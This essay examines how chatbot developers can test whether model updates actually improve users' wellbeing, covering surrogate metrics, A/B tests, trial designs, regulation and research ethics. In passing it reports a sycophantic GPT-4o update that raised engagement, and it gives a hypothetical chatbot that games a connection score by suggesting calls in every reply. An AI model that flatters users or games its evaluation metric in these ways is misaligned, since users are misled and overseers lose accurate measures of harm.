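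A smaller trial compared versions of the same chatbot, which is closer to what a developer does when it updates a model. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) started with a scripted chatbot that comments on people's food diaries. One group used the scripted chatbot, a second got the same messages rephrased by a language model, and a third got the rephrased messages plus counseling from a language model. In a separate test before the trial, 20 people compared scripted and rephrased messages and chose the rephrased ones about 65% of the time.

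After seven weeks, the 81 people who completed the trial showed no consistent benefit to diet or mood from either addition. The researchers made 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, and one was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. People with the full version used the chatbot on more days than those with the scripted one, but the full version also prompted them every Friday to try the counseling.

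The paper's conclusion that such models cannot improve people's diets is too strong. With 27 people per group, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about 0.77 SD by Lehr's formula, and even with repeated measurements it could have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also used a small language model. Still, the preference for rephrased messages was not evidence that they would help. Two far larger trials, Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer models and Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic ones, found a similar gap between what people liked and how they fared.

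### How to validate a surrogate

Each trial measures an update's effect on the score and its effect on the outcome. A developer that has run many trials can plot one effect against the other, with one point per trial. If the updates that raised the score most also helped users most, the developer can fit a line through the points and use it to predict the next update's effect on the outcome from its effect on the score. It then needs to check the predictions against trials that it did not use to fit the line.

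Chance alone can make effects on a response score appear to predict effects on a user outcome. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on at a workshop about predicting long-term effects. They warn that when both measurements come from the same users, their errors are correlated. For example, suppose satisfaction and well-being have a correlation of 0.4 among users, and a developer runs a hundred trials that compare a model with itself. Whenever one arm happens to get more contented people, it will look better on both measures, so the measured effects will also have a correlation of about 0.4 across the trials, even though the model has no real effect in any of them.

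A developer can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's users in two, then measuring the effect on satisfaction in one half and on well-being in the other. The problem largely doesn't affect offline scores, since they don't depend on which users were in the trial.

Trials that test a response score against a user outcome are still affected by noise in that outcome. Suppose the true effects of different updates on well-being typically vary by 0.05 SD, and each trial has 1,000 people per arm. The chance error in each result would be about 0.045 SD, nearly as large as the effects themselves. Even a score that predicted the true effects perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.75 with the measured ones. After 20 such trials, with 40,000 participants in all, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about 0.45 to 0.9, so a developer could tell that the score was useful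 but could not estimate precisely how well it predicted the outcome.

### Predicting A/B tests at Meta

Engagement is much easier to measure than well-being, and Meta has validated an offline score for it. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. To evaluate a new version of Meta's assistant, they had it reply in 4,832 fixed conversations and averaged the classifier's scores. They then predicted the change in engagement using a formula fitted to earlier A/B tests, which combined the change in that average with three other facts about the two versions being compared.

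The researchers froze the formula and applied it to later A/B tests. The final batch contained eight tests with 113 comparisons between a new version and its control. The formula predicted a clear rise or fall in 75 comparisons and was right in 58 of them. It correctly predicted 58 of the 68 comparisons that had a clear result. The F1 score, which combines these two success rates, was 81.1%. The formula never predicted a rise when engagement clearly fell, or a fall when it clearly rose.

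| Comparisons | F1, classifier alone | F1, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| All 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| 35 between models of different capability tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| 78 between models of the same tier | 63.0% | 66.7% |

When the two models came from different tiers, the classifier alone got the direction wrong in 31 of 35 comparisons. This looks like the surrogate paradox in real data, because a score trained to predict which users would return usually favored the model that brought fewer of them back. The formula corrected the error mainly by including whether the new model was in a higher or lower tier than its control.

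That correction helps little with most behavioral changes, which don't change the tier. Within a tier, the formula's advantage over the classifier alone was small enough to be due to chance. The overall figure also depends heavily on a few large tests, because five of the eight supplied 110 of the 113 comparisons. If every test is weighted equally, F1 falls to 63.0%.

All of this concerns engagement, which the researchers themselves distinguish from user welfare. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 brought people back more often. If so, an evaluator that accurately predicted engagement would have favored the update.

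But the method would work for other outcomes. Li, Nath and colleagues had 489 comparisons from 27 experiments across all their analyses. A company that runs that many A/B tests could start building the same kind of record for loneliness by surveying a random sample of users in each arm.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A developer may also want to replace a late outcome with early ones, such as depression at six months with what users report after two weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measures for this purpose. The method uses two datasets. One is an experiment that is too short to include the late outcome. The other follows people for long enough to include both the early measures and the late outcome, but doesn't record any treatment. In the long dataset, researchers estimate the average late outcome for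 people with each combination of early measures *s*:

$$\mu(s) = E[Y \mid S = s]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the arms:

$$\text{estimated effect} = E[\mu(S) \mid \text{new}] - E[\mu(S) \mid \text{old}]$$

Suppose that among past users, each extra point of loneliness at two weeks predicts 0.5 points more depression at six months, and each weekly hour with friends predicts 0.2 points less. A new model lowers loneliness by 1 point but also reduces users' time with friends by 2 hours a week. The index, which combines both measures, predicts that depression will fall by 0.1 points (−0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1), while loneliness alone would predict a fall of 0.5 points.

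The estimate is right if the experiment was properly randomized, the early measures together satisfy Prentice's condition, and they predict the late outcome equally well in both datasets. Adding more early measures makes Prentice's condition more plausible, since the treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome without changing any of them.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters there, using data from three other sites. The predictions came close to the effects on employment measured over nine years. The result is encouraging, but early employment predicts later employment unusually well, and early opinions of a chatbot may be much worse at predicting later depression.

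Unmeasured differences between people can also bias the index. For example, users with more free time may both chat more now and feel better later, even if chatting does nothing for them. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which predictions from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

The index has done better as a guide to decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that at Netflix, the index and the two-month result agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was significant. But about 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. If Netflix had launched every change for which the index showed a significant gain, the two-month results would have confirmed 79%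 of those launches. Netflix would also have missed 35% of the changes that turned out to be beneficial.

The workshop experts largely agreed that early and late effects on platforms' metrics seldom have opposite signs. They named changes to content quality as one exception. Facebook, for instance, turned off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Making a model less flattering is arguably a change to content quality, so early results may be a less reliable guide to its later effects than they usually are for platforms.

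### Combining logs, a small experiment and a simulator

Companies can't tell from their huge logs of conversations alone which model is better for users when those users choose their own model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines such logs with a small randomized experiment and a simulator that runs any model on stored prompts.

The experiment shows how well people do, on average, after a given reply to a given prompt. The simulator shows how often each model would give that reply. Together they give the value of model *a* for prompt *x*:

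$$q(x,a) = E_{M \sim \text{sim}(x,a)}[\,r(x,M)\,]$$

Here *M* is a reply that the simulator draws from the model, and *r*(*x*, *M*) is the average outcome after that reply in the experiment. Suppose 40% of people who ask about a quarrel with their sister make up with her if the reply suggests phoning her, and 30% do otherwise. If the new model suggests phoning in 70% of its replies and the old one in 20%, then 37% of the new model's users will make up with their sister, compared with 32% of the old model's.

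This calculation is valid without the logs, which only make the estimates of *r* less noisy. That helps most when the experiment is tiny. One benchmark used 2,000 logged ratings to help choose which model should summarize a news article. Using the logs reduced the loss from choosing the wrong model by about a quarter when there were 20 randomized ratings, but ignoring the logs worked slightly better when there were 200.

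The method treats the reply itself as the surrogate and assumes, much as Prentice does, that for a given prompt and reply, it makes no difference to the user which model wrote the reply. That is reasonable for a single answer, but Jin and Syrgkanis say that their assumptions generally fail in conversations with many turns, because what users write next depends on unrecorded facts about them. The method is therefore better suited to outcomes such as whether a student solves the next problem than to outcomes such as loneliness after a month of chatting. It also covers only models that were in the experiment, so it can make a trial cheaper but can't replace a trial of the next model.

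### When past trials justify relying on a score

Suppose a developer has run 20 trials of earlier updates and measured users' loneliness after three months in each. It fitted a formula to the first 12 trials, and the formula then correctly predicted the results of most of the other eight. The developer could reasonably release the next update based on its offline score if the update resembles the earlier ones, its score falls within their range, and the predicted benefit is large compared with the formula's past errors.

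Resemblance to earlier trials matters because surrogates generally work only within one class of experiment, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A formula that platforms learned from changes to notifications could badly mispredict the effects of changes to ranking. Likewise, 20 trials of a model's tone would not justify relying on the score for an update that adds memory or voice. A formula for average loneliness would also give no assurance about self-harm, which would have been very rare in those trials.

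The available trials may also include too few harmful changes. Companies stop experiments that are going badly, so most of their long trials test changes that looked harmless at first. A developer could have good evidence that its formula works for helpful updates but almost none that it works for harmful ones. To correct this, the developer would have to keep surveying users after withdrawing a bad model from them.

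This justification no longer holds once the developer starts training its model to raise the score. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and so sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. Similarly, a chatbot could gain points for encouraging real-world connection by learning to suggest calling a friend in every reply, even if no user makes a call.

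The relationship can also stop holding without any decision by the developer, for instance if many teenagers join or if users learn to skip the model's standard advice. Offline scores would still look normal because the test prompts stay the same. The developer would find out only by running another trial, and the workshop experts thought even a few long experiments were worthwhile for this purpose. If the new trial's result is well outside the range the formula predicted, the developer should go back to testing updates on people until it understands why.

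## Objections to requiring trials, and designs that answer them

At a November 2025 meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen called for rigorous clinical trials of any AI therapy tool, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A wider rule would also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, and would bar developers from saying that a change helps their users until a randomized trial had measured a user outcome.

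The main argument for such a rule is that evidence that is easier to get has misled careful people. Doctors expected the heart drugs to save lives, and a short version of a proven therapy seemed a sensible way to prevent self-harm until a trial suggested that it might increase it. Users can't easily check a developer's claim either, because they never see how they would have fared with the old model. Developers also have a reason to avoid trials, because a company that pays for one and finds no benefit loses an advertising claim that a competitor who never ran one can keep making.

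Under this rule, a company would need a trial to claim that a change helps users, but it could release the change without one. OpenAI could still have released its October 2025 update and reported 65% fewer undesired responses, but it would have needed a trial to say that people in distress were better off. Most objections to requiring trials apply much more strongly to a rule that forbids releasing anything untested.

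### How few trials there are

People who want more trials often cite the finding that only 16% of studies of language-model chatbots for mental health tested clinical efficacy, meaning whether symptoms fell. It comes from a review by Hua, Siddals and Ma in *World Psychiatry*, which covered 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. The review distinguished these efficacy tests from technical tests and from pilot studies of whether people would use a chatbot. It found that 77% of the language-model studies were still in early validation. Among studies of all chatbots, including scripted ones, 47% tested efficacy.

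The 16% figure is a share of published studies, so it doesn't mean that 16% of products have good evidence. Hua and colleagues defined the efficacy category by what researchers measured, so a study in it need not have been a randomized trial. Part of the gap also reflects how new the technology was, since early studies of a technology tend to be technical. The review's coverage ends before the Therabot trial came out in 2025.

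A broader review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026), covered 286 studies available by July 2025 and had similar results. In 137 of them, people only rated the chatbot's output or did not take part at all. The other 149 had a median of 101 participants. A two-arm trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 SD or larger.

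No developer of a general assistant appears to have published a randomized trial of how a change it shipped affected its users' lives. OpenAI's trial with MIT comes closest. It compared voice and text and measured loneliness, but it used recruited participants and voices with their own system prompts. Woebot's maker compared generative and scripted versions of its chatbot, but the study was too small to detect modest differences in symptoms. Koko's trial tested a feature on a live platform and measured contact with crisis services.

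*Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* is a protocol for a related test of Wysa, a mental health app. People with chronic pain will get the app with or without prompts that appear when they seem to need them. The first four-week trial is mainly meant to find out how often the prompts appear and whether people respond.

### Models change faster than trials finish

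OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a six-month trial of one version could easily end after that version had been replaced. Makers of health apps have had this problem for longer. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) describes three options for researchers who discover a flaw in an app during a trial. They can leave the flaw in and test something increasingly irrelevant. They can fix it without telling anyone, which makes the published result unreliable. Or they can fix it and report the change, but then readers will ask what the trial tested.

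Mohr and colleagues prefer the last option. They answer the readers' question by proposing that the trial test a principle, meaning a rule for how the app is supposed to help, while developers keep improving the software. The researchers write the principle down before the trial starts. For a chatbot it might be "a model that encourages people in distress to contact someone they trust will reduce their depressive symptoms." The developer could then reword the encouragement, fix bugs or make the detector faster, but couldn't add a mood diary, because any benefit might come from the diary.

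The paper's example is MyFitnessPal, a weight-loss app in which users set goals and log their food. A barcode scanner only makes logging easier, so the company could have added one during a trial of goals and logging. Adding social networking would have been a problem, because advice from other users and a feeling of accountability to them could help people lose weight in ways other than goals and logging.

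For a chatbot, the most disruptive change is a new underlying model, which alters far more than the replies to people in distress. The developer can give both arms the new model on the same day, so that they differ only in how the chatbot responds to distress. Mohr and colleagues suggest a similar approach for smaller additions, such as adding motivational messages to whatever the control group uses if researchers add similar ones to the app.

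Developers who see results during a trial could also, even unconsciously, keep changing the new version until it does better than the old one. To prevent this, researchers can hide the control arm's data from them. The developers can then see how people use the new version but not whether it is doing better than the old one.

For small design choices, Mohr and colleagues would let researchers randomize people within the treatment arm and adopt whichever option is ahead at *p* < 0.50 instead of the usual 0.05. The developer has to pick one of the options anyway, and one that is much better will probably be ahead even in a small sample. Picking either does no harm if they are equally good. Mohr and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general finding.

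The main drawback of this kind of trial is that the result is an average over versions. Suppose people use three versions in turn, in equal numbers, with effects of 0, 0.10 and 0.20 SD. The trial will show a benefit of 0.10 SD, half the benefit of the version still in use. If the order were reversed, the developer would be advertising a benefit that its current model no longer has. The developer can estimate the effect of the last version separately, but with only a third of the data.

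A developer may also be tempted to choose a principle so vague that everything fits it. "A supportive model" would cover both the flattering GPT-4o update and the version that replaced it. Offline tests can help by running the same prompts through every version to check that each still encourages contact with other people about as often as the first did. I would trust a trial of principles much more with this check, because retraining can remove a behavior without anyone intending it.

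### Randomizing each decision

Some questions don't need a long trial. In a micro-randomized trial, software randomly chooses what to do each time an occasion arises, and researchers measure what happens soon afterwards. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily reminder to take medication, for which each person could be randomized more than 100 times in four months. Similarly, a chatbot could suggest phoning a friend on a random half of the occasions when a user seems lonely, and ask about the user's mood two hours later either way.

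These trials need few people because each person provides many comparisons. With *N* people, *K* decisions each, and a correlation of ρ between two mood ratings from the same person, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

$$2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{NK}}$$

in SD units. With 100 people, 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.03 SD, so the trial can reliably detect an effect of about 0.09 SD. An ordinary trial that measured the same 100 people once could reliably detect only 0.57 SD.

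The formula assumes that the suggestion affects everyone equally and that its effect has worn off by the next decision. The second assumption is doubtful for many of the effects developers care about. Someone who phones a friend on Monday may feel better all week, including on Thursday, when the chatbot makes no suggestion. Every participant also gets a mixture of both conditions, so there is no separate group to compare them with after three months. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* makes the same distinction between short-term responses, which micro-randomized trials measure, and long-term outcomes, which ordinary trials measure. A developer could use a micro-randomized trial to work out when and how to suggest a phone call, then use an ordinary trial to find out whether a model that makes suggestions that way leaves people less lonely.

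### Trials cost too much

A developer already has users and supplies them with a model, so it avoids two of the large expenses of a clinical trial. It mostly has to pay people to answer surveys. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 people in each of two arms, and surveying them at the start and again after three months would cost $64,000 at $10 a survey. Nonresponse will raise the cost somewhat, and a trial with people at high risk also needs clinicians, but a company that can train a frontier model can afford this. A small startup might not be able to, in which case it can make claims only about its model's responses.

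Longer follow-up needn't be much more expensive if someone else is already collecting the data. Kohavi and colleagues point out that researchers can gather outcomes automatically from electronic health records, though a chatbot developer would need its users' permission.

A developer can also evaluate many updates together by keeping a small random group, known as a holdback, on an old version while everyone else gets each update. Suppose six updates in a year each lower loneliness by 0.03 SD. Testing any one of them takes about 17,800 people per arm. If the effects add up, the six together lower loneliness by 0.18 SD, which takes about 500 people per arm to detect. If the developer surveys 1,240 people on the new version, a holdback of about 310 gives the same precision.

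The developer won't learn which of the six updates helped, and a harmful one could go unnoticed among five good ones. The developer also has to keep an old model running for a year. Users in the holdback should still get urgent safety fixes, so the comparison will cover only the other changes.

### Waiting can do harm

In its October 2026 *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. This is a serious objection to any requirement that makes everyone wait. If an update would prevent 100 deaths a month, delaying it for six months would lead to 600 preventable deaths.

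A developer can run a trial without delaying the update for most users. For example, a developer with 900 million users can keep 5,000 of them on the old version for three months and give everyone else the new one immediately. It only has to wait until the trial ends to announce that the update helps.

A developer that would rather release the update gradually can randomize the order in which users get it. For example, it could divide users into four random groups, give the update to one more group every four weeks, and survey people in all the groups just before each switch. People with and without the update answer in the same week, so the season and the news affect both equally. By week 12, the first group has had the update for 12 weeks and the last group is about to get it, which ends the comparison because nobody is left on the old version. A rollout over two days, like that of the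 flattering GPT-4o update, is too quick to reveal any effect on people's lives. A slower rollout would also have exposed fewer people to that update.

Some changes shouldn't be delayed for even a few users. If a model explains how to tie a noose, the developer should fix it everywhere immediately. The old behavior is dangerous, the fix removes it, and the benefit doesn't depend on how users feel about the new reply. Withdrawing a bad update is similar. The argument for shipping immediately is much weaker when a change adds something meant to help, such as breathing exercises or a daily check-in, because the benefit then depends on how people react. The online skills course that may have increased self-harm was an addition of this kind.

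### Experimenting on people without asking

Researchers usually justify randomizing people by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which arm is better. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this uncertainty need only exist among experts as a group, so a doctor who favors one arm can still enroll patients. By this standard, a developer could compare two crisis responses that clinicians disagree about, but couldn't withhold crisis services from one arm.

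Whether people have to agree to take part is a separate question from equipoise. The best-known dispute about it concerns an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Facebook hid some of the positive posts in some users' News Feeds and some of the negative posts in others'. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. No effect was larger than 0.02 standard deviations.

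The critics' most basic complaint was that nobody had agreed to take part in the experiment. Facebook relied on the data policy that people accept when they open an account, whereas consent to research normally means knowing about a study and being free to refuse. The journal that published the paper later expressed concern that Facebook might not have followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had conducted it for its own purposes, so no independent body had weighed the risks to participants.

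Critics also objected to the aim of Facebook's experiment. The researchers hid friends' good news expecting that this might make people sadder, and they did not screen for depression. They did not tell people afterwards, so anyone who had a terrible week could not know that the company might have contributed. The tiny average effect is a poor defense, because a few people could still have been seriously harmed, and nobody was checking on them.

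Finally, a company that secretly learns how to change people's moods can use that knowledge for profit, and users who would leave if they knew about it don't get to make that choice. I think this worry is even stronger for chatbots, because people tell them things they would tell hardly anyone else.

Defenders reply that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, without their consent and without knowing how this affected them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes what Michelle Meyer calls the "A/B illusion", in which people object to an experiment comparing two policies but would accept either policy for everyone. In 2019 Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies of this reaction, with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. People were fairly comfortable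 with either printing the precautions on badges or putting them on posters, but less comfortable with randomizing patients between the two to learn which works better.

Researchers dispute how general this reaction is. Mazar and colleagues replicated it in one study but concluded from six modified versions that it "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the modified studies changed several things at once, including how many hospitals participants had to evaluate.

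Even if the reaction is common, it doesn't justify the Facebook experiment. Meyer and colleagues studied comparisons of two policies that people found acceptable, but many people would reject a policy of hiding their friends' good news. The research better supports trials in which clinicians would accept either arm. In such cases, it is hard to argue that imposing an untested update on everyone is more respectful than testing it on some.

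Ethics boards sometimes approve experiments without consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* compared advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination on Meta's platform, and the board waived consent because the researchers would see only aggregate statistics. Using only aggregate statistics protects people's privacy, but it doesn't address whether they would mind being in the experiment. It would be a weak reason to skip consent when randomizing how a chatbot answers someone who is suicidal.

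An outcome trial avoids much of this dispute because researchers have to ask people how lonely they are. The survey invitation can also say that participants may get different versions of the model, without saying which is new, and that they can leave at any time. So the trials the rule would require are easier to defend than the unannounced A/B tests that companies already run. However, people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

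### What regulators and guidelines ask for

The formal standards mostly cover medical products, and a general assistant usually falls outside them unless its maker offers it as a treatment. The chair of the FDA's committee opened the November 2025 meeting by saying it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health.

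The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. Members wanted stronger comparators than a waitlist, few exclusions, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well patients function. They also wanted to know how often the device would miss signs of danger. For a product that diagnosed and treated people without a clinician, they asked for extensive data from randomized trials. They thought independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

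In August 2026 the FDA suggested a more flexible approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. Makers would test a device on benchmarks and then provide "clinical confirmation" that it works in realistic use. The law firm WSGR notes that this would not always require a prospective study. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists alternatives, most of which measure the device's responses rather than patients' outcomes. They include running the device on past patients' data, having clinicians judge its output, and testing it with people who play patients.

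The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring it describes consists of repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations and checks for declining performance. None of these includes a comparison group, so they could show that a device had got worse but not that it had ever helped. Lenz adds that the agency has suggested this approach for other devices but has been reluctant to adopt it in practice. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the proposal drew hundreds of comments.

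The FDA already makes a similar trade in a pilot program called TEMPO. It may let participating makers of digital devices, including ones for depression, skip premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, patients must give "enhanced consent", which includes being told that the device is in a pilot.

Germany has a firmer deadline. Its doctors can prescribe approved health apps, which public insurers pay for, but the maker must show in a comparative study that using the app is better than not using it. An app with promising early data can be listed provisionally, normally for a year, while the maker completes the study. The maker must also report significant changes to the app. This is a reasonable model for claims about chatbots, although an app can pass without outperforming another app.

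In Britain, the evidence framework of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets its strictest standards for products that diagnose or treat people. These products should have evidence that they are effective compared with current care, and a plan to track their performance in use. The framework guides the health service's decisions but does not license products for sale.

Reporting guidelines make a trial easier to judge, though they don't require anyone to run one. Under CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, researchers should state which version of an AI system they tested and how they analyzed its errors. CHART, from 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Mohr and colleagues cite an older guideline, CONSORT-EHEALTH, when they ask researchers to report what they changed during a trial. A result for a product like ChatGPT is almost useless without a version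 and dates.

### A workable trial of a distress response

Suppose a developer has written a new way for its chatbot to respond to people in distress, and clinicians disagree about whether it is better than the current one. It could test the new response like this:

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | Adults with recent signs of distress who agree to take part |
| Comparator | The current response, with the same crisis safeguards and underlying model in both arms |
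| Primary outcome | PHQ-9 score 12 weeks after the first conversation in which a detector finds distress |
| Size | 1,280 people per arm who have such a conversation, from about 5,100 enrolled |
| Follow-up | Surveys by email or phone at 4 and 12 weeks, including people who have stopped using the chatbot |
| Oversight | An independent board that can pause the trial |

A trial needs 1,600 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, or about half a point on the PHQ-9. If starting scores have a correlation of 0.6 with final ones, adjusting for them removes 36% of the variance and reduces the number to 1,024. If 80% of people answer the last survey, the trial must enroll 1,280 per arm.

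Not everyone who enrolls will have another distressing conversation. If half do within a month, the developer has to enroll about 5,100 people, which takes about 256,000 invitations if 2% accept. The invitation should be worded carefully, since some people will be upset to learn that software has classified their conversations. As on Koko, the arms should be identical until the detector finds distress, so that the researchers can safely leave out people for whom it finds none.

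At $10 each, the surveys would cost about $100,000. Paying clinicians to respond to worrying answers about suicidal thoughts would probably cost more. Recruitment, the month of waiting for conversations and the follow-up would take roughly five months in total.

The board would review scores at four weeks, once half of the expected answers were in. It could pause the trial if people with the new response were worse off by more than 0.08 SD, or a little under half a point. The scores would cross that threshold about 5% of the time if the responses were equally good, and about 64% of the time if the new one were worse by 0.1 SD. The board would also review every report of self-harm as it came in, using a separate rule for pausing. Nobody would stop the trial early for an apparent benefit, because early results often exaggerate benefits.

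The developer should register all of this beforehand and commit to publishing the result. The 95% interval would extend about 0.07 SD, or 0.4 points, on either side of the estimate. If the whole interval favored the new response, the developer could say that the new response reduces depressive symptoms compared with the old one, and by how much. If the estimate were close to zero, the developer could say that any average effect on depression is probably smaller than half a point. The developer could say very little about suicide or self-harm, because a trial of this size would have far too few cases.
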